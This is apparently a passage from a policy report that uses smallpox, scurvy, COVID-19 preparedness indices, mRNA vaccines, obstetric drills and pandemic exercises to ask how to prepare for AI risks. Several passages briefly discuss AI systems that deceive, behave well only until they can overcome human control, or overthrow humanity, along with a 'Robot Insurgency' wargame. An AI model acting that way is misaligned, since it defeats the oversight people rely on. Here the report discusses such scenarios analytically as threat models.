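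These examples support a weaker conclusion than the Project wants. In each case, earlier generations could have known what the problem was, so the examples show that people neglect slow problems they can understand, not that anyone in 1780 could have prepared for electricity.

### Stopping until someone understands

People who think readiness requires understanding conclude that developers should stop, or at least slow down, until they have that understanding. Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI and thinks no other measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The AI Futures Project sees relatively few drawbacks in a treaty under which the United States and China would both slow down.

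Yudkowsky explains the conclusion with an example from engineering. If someone asked a competent aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing, the engineer would refuse. Engineers using those methods start with a design that should work for well-understood reasons, then take great care over everything that might still go wrong. Nobody has such a design for the virus, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence.

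Halting AI development is one way to prepare without understanding it, since inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without knowing how a model works. But governments that don't know where the dangerous threshold is would have to guess how far short of it to stop.

### Smallpox and scurvy

Smallpox vaccination is a test of the more general claim that protection requires understanding. In the late eighteenth century, country people knew that milkmaids who had caught cowpox usually survived smallpox. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner scratched material from a milkmaid's sore into a boy's skin and later exposed him to smallpox. The boy did not fall ill. Nobody yet knew that viruses existed. Even now, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, nobody has proved that the material contained cowpox virus.

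For the next 80 or 90 years, doctors kept the vaccine going mainly by passing it from one person's arm to another's. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* describes how they often lost it when the chain of people broke and sometimes passed on syphilis. In Naples, most people received vaccine taken from abandoned children until 1893, although a local doctor had developed a safer version from calves decades earlier. *The XIX century smallpox prevention in Naples* (Buonaguro, Tornesello and Buonaguro, 2015) links the practice to repeated outbreaks of syphilis and hepatitis. So ignorance made vaccination more dangerous than necessary, but vaccination still worked.

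Smallpox vaccination lasted partly because people could see when it failed. A successful vaccination left a sore within days, and smallpox was common enough for doctors to notice if vaccinated people caught it. A doctor whose vaccine had died could get more from another town or from an infected cow.

The Royal Navy's cure for scurvy seemed just as secure. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sick sailors, and citrus fruit worked best. Ulrich Tröhler's commentary for the James Lind Library (2003) points out that Lind gave no reason for choosing his treatments and then recommended storing the juice as a heated concentrate, which destroyed much of what made it work. The navy finally adopted lemon juice in 1795. Scurvy admissions at its Haslar hospital fell from 1,457 in 1780 to two from 1806 to 1810, according to Maciej Cegłowski's history of the cure on the blog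 Idle Words (2010).

In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. People used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and many believed that acid prevented scurvy, so the sourer limes looked like an improvement. But in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick, Hume and colleagues found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as strong against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless.

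Few people noticed at the time, because scurvy can take four to eight months to appear and steamships had shortened voyages enough that most sailors got fresh food before they could fall ill. The navy discovered the problem in 1875, when it sent two ships to the Arctic with lime juice and both crews suffered severely from scurvy by the end of the first winter. In the 1850s, the crew of an Arctic ship supplied with lemon juice had stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two years.

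Doctors then began to doubt the cure. A medical editorial, *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), asked whether lime juice was a "mere fetich" and leaned towards the theory that tainted food caused scurvy. It cited an experiment in which monkeys fed freshly opened tinned meat stayed well, while others fed sour meat fell ill. A daily apple or banana made the illness milder but did not prevent it.

This theory influenced Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, from 1901 to 1904. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes organisers who tasted the provisions themselves and looked for a chemist to analyse them. Scurvy broke out anyway, and fresh seal meat helped to cure it. Scott concluded that preserved meat was to blame, so he replaced it with seal on his next sledge journey. To save weight, he had the seal boiled repeatedly, which destroyed its vitamin C,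 and he and both his companions developed scurvy. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) says doctors did not generally accept the vitamin explanation until about 1920.

Lemon juice protected sailors for as long as the navy kept using it on long voyages. The protection failed when the navy changed the remedy without knowing which of its properties mattered, at a time when voyages were too short to show whether it still worked. Doctors discovered problems with smallpox vaccine sooner because vaccinated people were still being exposed to smallpox.

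AI has features of both cases. Developers can quickly spot many failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, and correct them without fully understanding how the chatbot works. But they often replace their models, and a safeguard that worked on one model may depend on something the next one lacks. When a danger is rare, years without an accident may mean that the safeguard works or that nothing has tested it. Most importantly, doctors and the navy could learn from fatal mistakes because their institutions survived them, and an AI disaster might not leave institutions able to do the same.

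### Whether people can understand AI before they build it

The history of scurvy also supports the main reply to Yudkowsky, that people come to understand things by working with them. Two scientists studying another disease happened to use guinea pigs, which, like humans, need vitamin C in their diet, and the animals developed scurvy. Once researchers could produce scurvy in an animal, others soon worked out that a deficiency caused it.

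AI researchers are trying something similar with "model organisms", test settings where they can produce and study misbehaviour in real models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, says people can fail at alignment many times and recover, since no new model will be far enough ahead of the rest to take over. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction to 5–8 per cent, from 40–50 per cent.

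These are good reasons to study AI systems, but weaker reasons to build stronger ones now. Researchers still understand existing models poorly, so they could keep learning from them for years during a halt. But what they learned might not carry over to superintelligence. Leike says alignment research is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman, and each new generation makes that less true. Experiments on guinea pigs could help explain scurvy in sailors because both need vitamin C for the same reason, but nobody knows whether a weak model's deception has the same causes as a superintelligence's would.

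A discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reached the same impasse. One participant thought it obvious that tests mean something different once an AI could confidently take over, but found little behind the disagreement except "a brute difference in intuition". According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open questions including what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

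Another reply is that most harm from AI is survivable. Yudkowsky accepts that some imaginable mistakes with superintelligence would not wipe out humanity, but says this doesn't help if others would. That seems right, but it also limits the argument to mistakes that humanity could not survive. For fraud, most cyberattacks and job losses, people can learn from failure, as the vaccinators did, without understanding everything first.

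### How much understanding is enough

Anyone who wants to halt AI until people understand it also has to say when the halt could end. Yudkowsky and Soares say it might be possible to go close to the danger if people knew "exactly how intelligence worked" and exactly how AI behaviour would change as capabilities grew. NASA did not have such complete foresight about the Mars Observer. Yudkowsky's engineering standard requires only a design that ought to work for straightforward and well-understood reasons. Nor does he demand perfect safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could carry out a decisive task. He thinks people who don't understand the system will fail to meet even that standard.

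Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, sets a far stricter standard. Transformer reports him saying that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to bring its risk down to what people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. It also reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. A risk a million times smaller would be one in four million. By a common statistical rule, a developer who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in four million would therefore take about 12 million failure-free trials, all on systems capable of causing the catastrophe. Nobody could run those trials, so most of the evidence would have to come from understanding the systems.

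None of these standards specifies who would judge whether developers had met it. Krueger refers to "an acceptable level" of risk without giving a figure. A halt with no agreed standard could last indefinitely, or it could end when a company that wanted to resume declared that it understood enough.

The history of scurvy suggests a more modest standard. Fourteen years before anyone isolated vitamin C, Chick and colleagues showed that the change of fruit mattered by measuring how well each juice protected animals. By this standard, people understand an AI system well enough if they know which changes would defeat its safeguards and can detect a failure before it does irreparable harm. Developers can partly do this for a chatbot that might give dangerous instructions. For a system that might behave well only until it could overcome human control, they would need a test that does not rely on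 its behaviour, and nobody yet has one that is reliable enough.

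## Whether general tools and plans work against an unforeseen threat: evidence from COVID-19

People who favour building general capacity expect tools, plans and reserves made for one danger to help against another. COVID-19 is the best-measured test of that idea, because researchers had scored almost every country's preparedness about two months before the first reports of the virus. It was also a fairly easy test, since scientists knew several relatives of the virus and governments had plans for other pandemics, even though nobody had foreseen this particular one. General preparations that failed against COVID-19 would be unlikely to work against something much stranger.

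### The scores and the deaths

The scores came from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019. Analysts answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries and scored each country out of 100 in six categories. Five concern health directly: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, and keeping international commitments. The sixth is the "risk environment", which includes how well the government works and how much confidence people have in it. The average overall score was 40.2, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States came first overall but 19th for its risk environment, according to *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness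 gaps*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the scores with early results in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their figures for eight of them show how badly the two could diverge:

| Country | Score in 2019 (world rank) | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
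|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 (1st) | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 (2nd) | 495 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 (3rd) | 326 |
| Australia | 75.5 (4th) | 4 |
| Canada | 75.3 (5th) | 145 |
| South Korea | 70.2 (9th) | 5 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 (35th) | 4 |
| Slovakia | 47.9 (52nd) | 5 |

Abbey and colleagues ranked all 36 countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries combined. New Zealand came first, and Britain and the Netherlands came last. Countries with better index ranks tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two rankings. The recovery figures are unreliable, since New Zealand had more recoveries than cases (a rate of 124 per cent), but the differences in deaths are much harder to dismiss.

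High-scoring countries didn't find the virus much sooner either. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, studied the 26 countries that had reported cases brought from China by 20 February 2020. How soon a country found its first case depended mostly on how many infected travellers it was likely to have received, and little on its score. The scores also didn't predict reported deaths up to July 2020. Age was a better predictor, with each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

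### Why prepared countries seemed to do worse

These early studies counted deaths while the virus was still spreading between countries, and it reached many high-scoring countries early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and Britain for longer. At first, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

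High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for this by calculating how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

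ratio = D / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here D is excess deaths, the number of deaths above the number expected in normal times. For each age group i, pᵢ is the country's population and uᵢ is the American death rate from COVID-19. A ratio of 2 means that twice as many people died as would have at American rates.

Suppose two countries each have a million people and 1,950 excess deaths, and the American rate is 1 per cent for people over 65 and 0.05 per cent for everyone else. In the first country, a fifth of the people are over 65, so the expected number of deaths is 2,000 + 400 = 2,400 and the ratio is about 0.8. In the second, only a twentieth are over 65, so the expected number is 500 + 475 = 975 and the ratio is 2. The countries have the same death rate, but the younger one has done much worse given the age of its population.

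Using excess deaths also reduces the problem of undercounting. Countries with few laboratories miss many COVID-19 deaths and also get low preparedness scores, so reported deaths make badly prepared countries look safer than they were. Ledesma and colleagues cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths as the official figures. A later analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found no link between the index and reported cases in the first 100 days of a country's outbreak. But when the analysis used estimates of all infections, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 13.5 per cent fewer infections. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also attribute much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and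 earlier outbreaks.

With both corrections, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, as the index's makers had hoped. Across 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, each five extra points was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, after they adjusted for national income. The world average ratio was 1.79, so for a typical country ten extra points would correspond to nearly a quarter fewer deaths.

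But the result depends on which estimates of excess deaths researchers use. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. Many low-scoring countries don't keep reliable records of deaths, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models, and IHME's figures for those countries are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but nobody can check the estimates without reliable records, and three of the eight authors worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

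Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of this problem by studying only countries with complete monthly death records, 59 in all. They compared deaths from 2020 to 2024 with the trend from the five years before. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened once the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones, and within each group it was not statistically significant in most years. The score therefore seems partly to measure wealth and working institutions. But the sample leans towards richer countries, so the study can't show what happened where estimates of deaths differ most.

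The index seems to measure capacities that help against familiar diseases. According to New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, researchers studying pre-pandemic data found that the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for each ten-point rise in the score. Wealth may also explain part of that fall. But the evidence that the same capacities helped against a new disease is weaker and more disputed.

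### Trust and the ability to act

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) analysed 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness and COVID-19 outcomes. They estimated infections per person and deaths per infection up to September 2021, and adjusted both for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as age, altitude and income. The index, a similar WHO evaluation and measures of health-care capacity all failed to explain the remaining differences. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but kept both infections and deaths per infection low.

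Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent. Trust could have this effect because people are more willing to stay at home or get vaccinated if they believe the advice and expect their neighbours to follow it too. Among richer countries, the more trusting ones vaccinated more people.

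But a comparison of countries can't show that trust was the cause. Low trust often goes with inequality and corruption, which could do harm in other ways. Trust had no link with deaths per infection, and the environmental and economic conditions in the study left about 60 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that trust went with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries, and *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports a similar pattern among Americans. The pattern is therefore probably not an accident of one dataset, though these studies also show only a correlation.

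Ledesma and Bollyky both relied on IHME's estimates, so the data alone don't explain why they disagree about preparedness, but their choice of outcome may. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by deaths per infection, so preparedness could be linked to each too weakly to detect and still be detectably linked to their product. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for body weight and smoking. A good health system might improve both, so the adjustment may have removed some of the benefit they were looking for.

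The two studies come closer to agreeing about trust. Ledesma and colleagues found fewer deaths where people had more confidence in their government. The risk environment had the strongest link to deaths of any category in their study, and only that link held when they used the other estimates of deaths. They also found a strong link between government effectiveness and deaths, but Bollyky and colleagues did not.

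The United States is the clearest case of a country that failed to use its tools well. It had the highest score in the world on the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma's study had lower age-adjusted death ratios. States followed different strategies, early rules slowed the spread of testing, and officials gave mixed messages. NTI's *Risky Business* acknowledges that the index drew on public information about national capacities and left out testing in individual states. A country can have excellent laboratories without anyone having clear authority to coordinate their use.

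### From a genome to a vaccine trial in 66 days

Messenger-RNA vaccine technology was the tool that carried over best. These vaccines contain genetic instructions for a protein from a virus. A person's cells follow the instructions to make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturers can target a different virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the process the same, so researchers call the method a *platform*.

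Vaccine designers still have to choose which protein to use. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. Designers want to expose the immune system to the spike in its pre-fusion shape, but the protein tends to spring into its later one. Researchers working on MERS, a deadly coronavirus identified in 2012, found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with proline, a stiff amino acid, held it in the earlier shape. The altered spike produced a stronger and broader antibody response than the natural one, according to the review *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*. NIAID, the US government's infectious-disease research institute, dates the resulting vaccine design to 2017.

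So when a new coronavirus appeared, researchers already knew what to put in the vaccine. Gigafact, a fact-checking organisation, gives the dates for the one that NIAID developed with the company Moderna:

| Date in 2020 | Step | Earlier work it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome online | Fast methods of reading genomes |
| 13 January | Moderna finalises the design | Research on SARS and MERS, which had identified the spike as the target and shown how to stabilise it |
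| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | A manufacturing process that mainly needed new instructions |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch | Tests and procedures for preparing trial vaccines |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | Nine earlier Moderna vaccines for infectious diseases that had reached trials |

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counts 66 days from the release of the genome to the first dose. Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020) starts from the day the company settled on its design, two days after the genome was released. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a Zika vaccine.

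The partners had also been planning a practice run. According to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, they began work on the new virus as a dry run, to test how quickly they could respond to a dangerous one. They had a working relationship and a plan before they knew they were facing a pandemic.

The platform saved time in manufacturing, but researchers finished the design in two days only because of years of work on related viruses. The two proline changes stabilise the spikes of a wide range of coronaviruses, according to *Nanoparticle display of prefusion coronavirus spike elicits S1-focused cross-reactive antibody response*. *High-throughput identification of prefusion-stabilizing mutations in SARS-CoV-2 spike* reports that all the COVID-19 vaccines used in the United States included them. If the new virus had come from a family that nobody had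 studied, Moderna could have manufactured instructions for a protein just as fast, but it might have picked the wrong protein or the wrong shape.

This success had limits. The first results came from only 45 volunteers, all aged 55 or under, larger trials took most of the year, and countries did not begin vaccinating the public widely until December. Until then, people had to rely on masks, tests and distancing, which depended much more on governments and trust. Work on a MERS vaccine helped to protect people from COVID-19, but MERS still has no approved vaccine, as *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* noted in 2026. There was probably little money to be made from one, because MERS had caused only 2,627 confirmed cases.

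WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, want to repeat this success deliberately. In July 2024 they asked researchers to study whole families of viruses and other pathogens that can infect people, including families that nobody expects to cause a pandemic, according to WHO's *Public health round-up*. Researchers would work out how to make a vaccine for one member of each family and use that work as a guide to the rest. For example, *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* argues that work on Nipah, a virus that causes regular outbreaks, could help against its relatives. This is a good way to prepare for an unknown virus, but it requires researchers to understand known viruses very well.

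### The wrong pandemic

The index had ranked Britain first in the world for rapid response, but the country had prepared mainly for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its plans were inadequate for the one that came. The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza pandemic and concentrated on coping with the consequences. That assumption gives officials little reason to build a large-scale system for testing and contact tracing.

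The Inquiry also found that Britain lacked resilience, because many people were already in poor health, and hospitals and care services ran close to capacity even in normal times. Spare beds and a healthier population would have helped in almost any pandemic. The Inquiry's ten recommendations include a much simpler system for civil emergencies, an independent body responsible for preparedness, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

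South Korea had learned from MERS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19. A traveller brought it into the country in 2015, and it infected almost 200 people, many of them in hospitals. The government then changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and trace the contacts of infected people. In early 2020 it used those powers to start testing widely within weeks. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after suffering badly from SARS, another coronavirus, in 2003. On 31 December 2019, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms.

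Recent experience can't fully explain why both places kept infections low at first. New Zealand did as well with almost no experience of SARS, though it helped to be an island that could close its borders. Toronto had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, but by May 2020 Canada had nearly 30 times as many COVID-19 deaths per million as South Korea. Experience also helped more with some tasks than others. Bollyky and colleagues found that Taiwan did well at preventing infections but had a high death rate among people who caught the virus.

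South Korea was also lucky, because it had prepared for a particular kind of disease, much as Britain had, and the next pandemic happened to resemble MERS more than influenza. If it had been influenza, Britain's plan might have looked far-sighted. WHO has since begun to encourage countries to plan for groups of diseases that spread in the same way. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a programme that covers influenza, coronaviruses and other respiratory diseases together, because they require many of the same actions. Planners who follow this approach still need to know how the next virus is likely to spread, even though they don't have to guess which virus it will be.

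### Which AI risks have relatives

The virus that causes COVID-19 was new, but it belonged to a known family, and the tools that worked best had been built for that family. Trust and recent experience probably helped people use them. Some risks from AI also resemble known ones. Attacks on software are an example, as the history of bug-finding tools showed. Banks can still delay suspicious payments when fraudsters use AI. If someone used AI to spread a known virus, the same vaccine platforms and masks could be used against it as in a natural outbreak. But if AI helped someone design a pathogen unlike any that researchers had studied, the researchers might not know which protein to put in a vaccine.

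Ordinary recessions are only a loose precedent for mass unemployment caused by AI. Governments know how to pay benefits and retrain workers, but those measures are usually designed for people who will eventually find other jobs. If AI could do most of those jobs too, benefits would still keep people fed, but retraining might achieve very little.

The worst cases of loss of control only partly resemble familiar threats. Spies conceal their loyalties and computer worms copy themselves, so security agencies have experience of limiting access and watching for suspicious behaviour. But that experience, like defences built against criminals, may be of little use against an AI system far more capable than any opponent they have faced. Trust would help people follow a warning about such a system, but it wouldn't give them a way to stop it.

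Safety tools for AI might still carry over from one model to the next, much as the proline changes carried over from MERS. If developers keep building models in similar ways, as Lazar expects, a method that exposes deception in one may work on its successor. However, virologists could tell from the genome within days that the new virus was a coronavirus, whereas developers have no comparably reliable way to tell whether a new model will fail in the ways they have already studied.

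## Whether institutions can rehearse for what they cannot picture

In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts discuss an invented crisis and play through it in their own roles. An exercise about AI can show how an institution behaves under pressure, even though the invented crisis will probably look quite different from any real one. Participants find out who is allowed to decide, who has to call whom, and which powers everyone assumed somebody else had. A health minister might discover that she cannot legally order hospitals to share their beds, and that limit on her powers is real even if the disease in the script never appears.

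Practising the response to a disease teaches a doctor nothing about how likely the disease is. Similarly, if players start a war in half the runs of a game about AI, that does not mean a real war has a 50 per cent chance. It is less obvious whether practising for one crisis makes people better at handling another. Even practice for the right crisis can fail, so it helps to begin with emergencies that people understand well.

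### Practising for births that go wrong

The midwife who has learned to free a baby's stuck shoulder probably learned on a mannequin. In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced a one-day course in which midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists rehearsed such emergencies together. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported the results in 2006. They used the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition out of ten from its colour, pulse, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. The review *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* gives the rates:

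| Outcome | 1998–1999, before training | 2001–2003, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apgar score of 6 or less at five minutes | 86.6 per 10,000 births | 44.6 per 10,000 births |
| Brain injury from lack of oxygen | 27.3 per 10,000 births | 13.6 per 10,000 births |

*Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, by Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), reports that 49 babies had low scores and 15 had brain injuries among the 11,030 births in the second period. At the earlier rates, there would have been about 96 and 30. The University of Bristol's *Delivering better birthdays* reports that nerve injuries after a stuck shoulder also fell by 70 per cent. Another review, *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, found no change in stillbirths.

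These are large improvements, but comparing one hospital before and after a course can't show that the course caused them. Other things may have changed at Southmead in those years, and the people who ran the course had invented it. *THISTLE* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial to test whether the benefit would spread beyond "enthusiastic early adopter" hospitals. Twelve large Scottish maternity units agreed to take part. The researchers randomly split them into three groups of four that would start six months apart, so they could compare trained units with untrained ones over the same period. Each unit sent four staff on a two-day course, and they then trained their colleagues.

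The benefit did not clearly spread. Across 87,204 births, the share of babies with low scores rose from 1.32 per cent before the training to 1.59 per cent after it. Scores may have been getting worse for other reasons, so the researchers adjusted for changes over time. Using the units' planned start dates, they found that the odds of a low score were 21 per cent lower after training, with a plausible range from a 37 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. The difference disappeared when they used the actual start dates. If the course had caused the apparent fall, the second analysis should have shown it at least as clearly. Papageorgiou and colleagues, who use the course at their hospital in Hannover, list the trial under "worsened outcomes", but the adjusted figures show no clear effect in either direction.

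Two of the twelve units never ran the course, and others left out important parts. Several even skipped the session on stuck shoulders. The researchers could not measure what share of staff each unit trained, but thought it unlikely that any had reached the 90 to 95 per cent associated with good results elsewhere. The trial therefore leaves open whether the full course works, but it shows that a national health service struggled to deliver it, even with a ready-made package and an emergency that every midwife recognises. A government that wants to train whole ministries for an AI crisis should expect at least as much trouble.

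Another obstetric study gives a better idea of what practice trains. In it, 19 teams of six staff treated a simulated case of eclampsia, a dangerous seizure in pregnancy. In the faster teams, someone announced the emergency aloud sooner, people confirmed their instructions, and staff left the room less often. Members' scores on knowledge tests did not predict their team's speed. These are only correlations in a small number of teams, but they suggest that coordination is a separate skill that well-informed people can lack.

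Coordination alone doesn't seem to be enough either. Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues report in *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies* that general team training borrowed from aviation had not improved birth outcomes, while training in both teamwork and specific obstetric emergencies had. This weakens the hope that practicing for one kind of crisis will prepare people for every other kind.

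### Cygnus

Britain and the United States each held a large pandemic exercise in the few years before COVID-19. Both exercises simulated an influenza pandemic, so they show what carried over to a real pandemic caused by a different virus.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes the three-day British exercise held in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight of the local partnerships that coordinate emergencies. They worked from the places they would have used in a real pandemic and contacted one another by phone and email. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, the pandemic was in its seventh week, could infect up to half the population and was expected to cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The government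 had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it.

Public Health England concluded that the chain of command was sound but that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of the many separate plans, and some relied on organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and depended on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care services could look after them. Participants also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment without any research on how the public would react.

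None of these findings depends on the virus being influenza. According to the UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus*, the government accepted all 22 recommendations and all were "taken forward", which could describe a finished job or a first meeting. Cygnus Reports, a site that campaigned for the release of this and similar documents, criticizes most of the reports for stating lessons without specific, achievable objectives.

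Some of the preparation did help in 2020. Cygnus had recommended getting emergency legislation ready, and in March 2020 Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week. Pica, a smaller exercise on family doctors, had recommended remote consultations, which became routine during the pandemic. But the weakness in social care recurred. In 2016, local officials had questioned discharging hospital patients into care homes. Hospitals in England did this in spring 2020 to free beds, often without testing the patients for the virus.

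Officials made the most progress on measures they could write down in advance, such as a law, and less on care places, which cost money every year whether or not a pandemic comes.

### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise consisted of four events in 2019 (City of Chicago, 2019). The first was a January tabletop exercise for staff of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the last was a four-day exercise in August involving federal, state and local governments, companies and charities. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China. According to HuffPost, the authorities declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

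HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its findings with legal authority, funding and planning. According to a more detailed summary of the earlier draft on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the federal government did not have enough money to respond to a severe pandemic, participants were unsure which agency did what, and HHS had trouble giving hospitals accurate and relevant information. Exercises are good at finding problems of this kind.

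HuffPost, relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, says the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. HHS completed its draft report in October 2019, American health officials learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December, and the final report followed in January 2020. No government could have rebuilt its stockpiles and rewritten its laws in the two months between the draft and the news from Wuhan, but it could have settled which agency was in charge. In March 2020 the White House was still moving the lead from HHS to FEMA, the disaster agency.

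Many of the problems were also much older than the exercise. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), in a report by its Democratic majority, notes that experts had warned for decades that poor planning would hamper the response to a new disease. American officials already had a good deal of evidence that they were unready. The exercise added more but gave no one the money or the duty to act on it.

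### Games about AI

The longest-running AI exercise with published results is Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game of four to five hours, usually with four teams playing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. The creators also find in-person games more instructive than the online version.

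Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 and identified twelve recurring patterns. Races between the teams tended to make the situation less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a team could lose its lead if a rival stole its technology. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

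These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is the recollections of three facilitators. People who have run a game many times notice things that a single player would miss, but they may also see what they expect to see. The designers chose the teams, the available moves and the pace of technology, so a pattern that appears in most games may reflect those choices more than how the world works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say an evaluation of what players learn is forthcoming.

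The research organisation RAND has run shorter exercises, and more of them. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. In each two-hour session, participants act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that every scenario is both an acute crisis and a sign that the world may be on its way to transformative AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of one of the nine, a "Robot Insurgency".

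RAND uses the sessions to work out what a government would need. After a scenario about AI and biological threats, for instance, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks, and playbooks for using both. These proposals may be good, but they are the considered opinions of people who spent two hours on a problem, and nobody has tested them yet.

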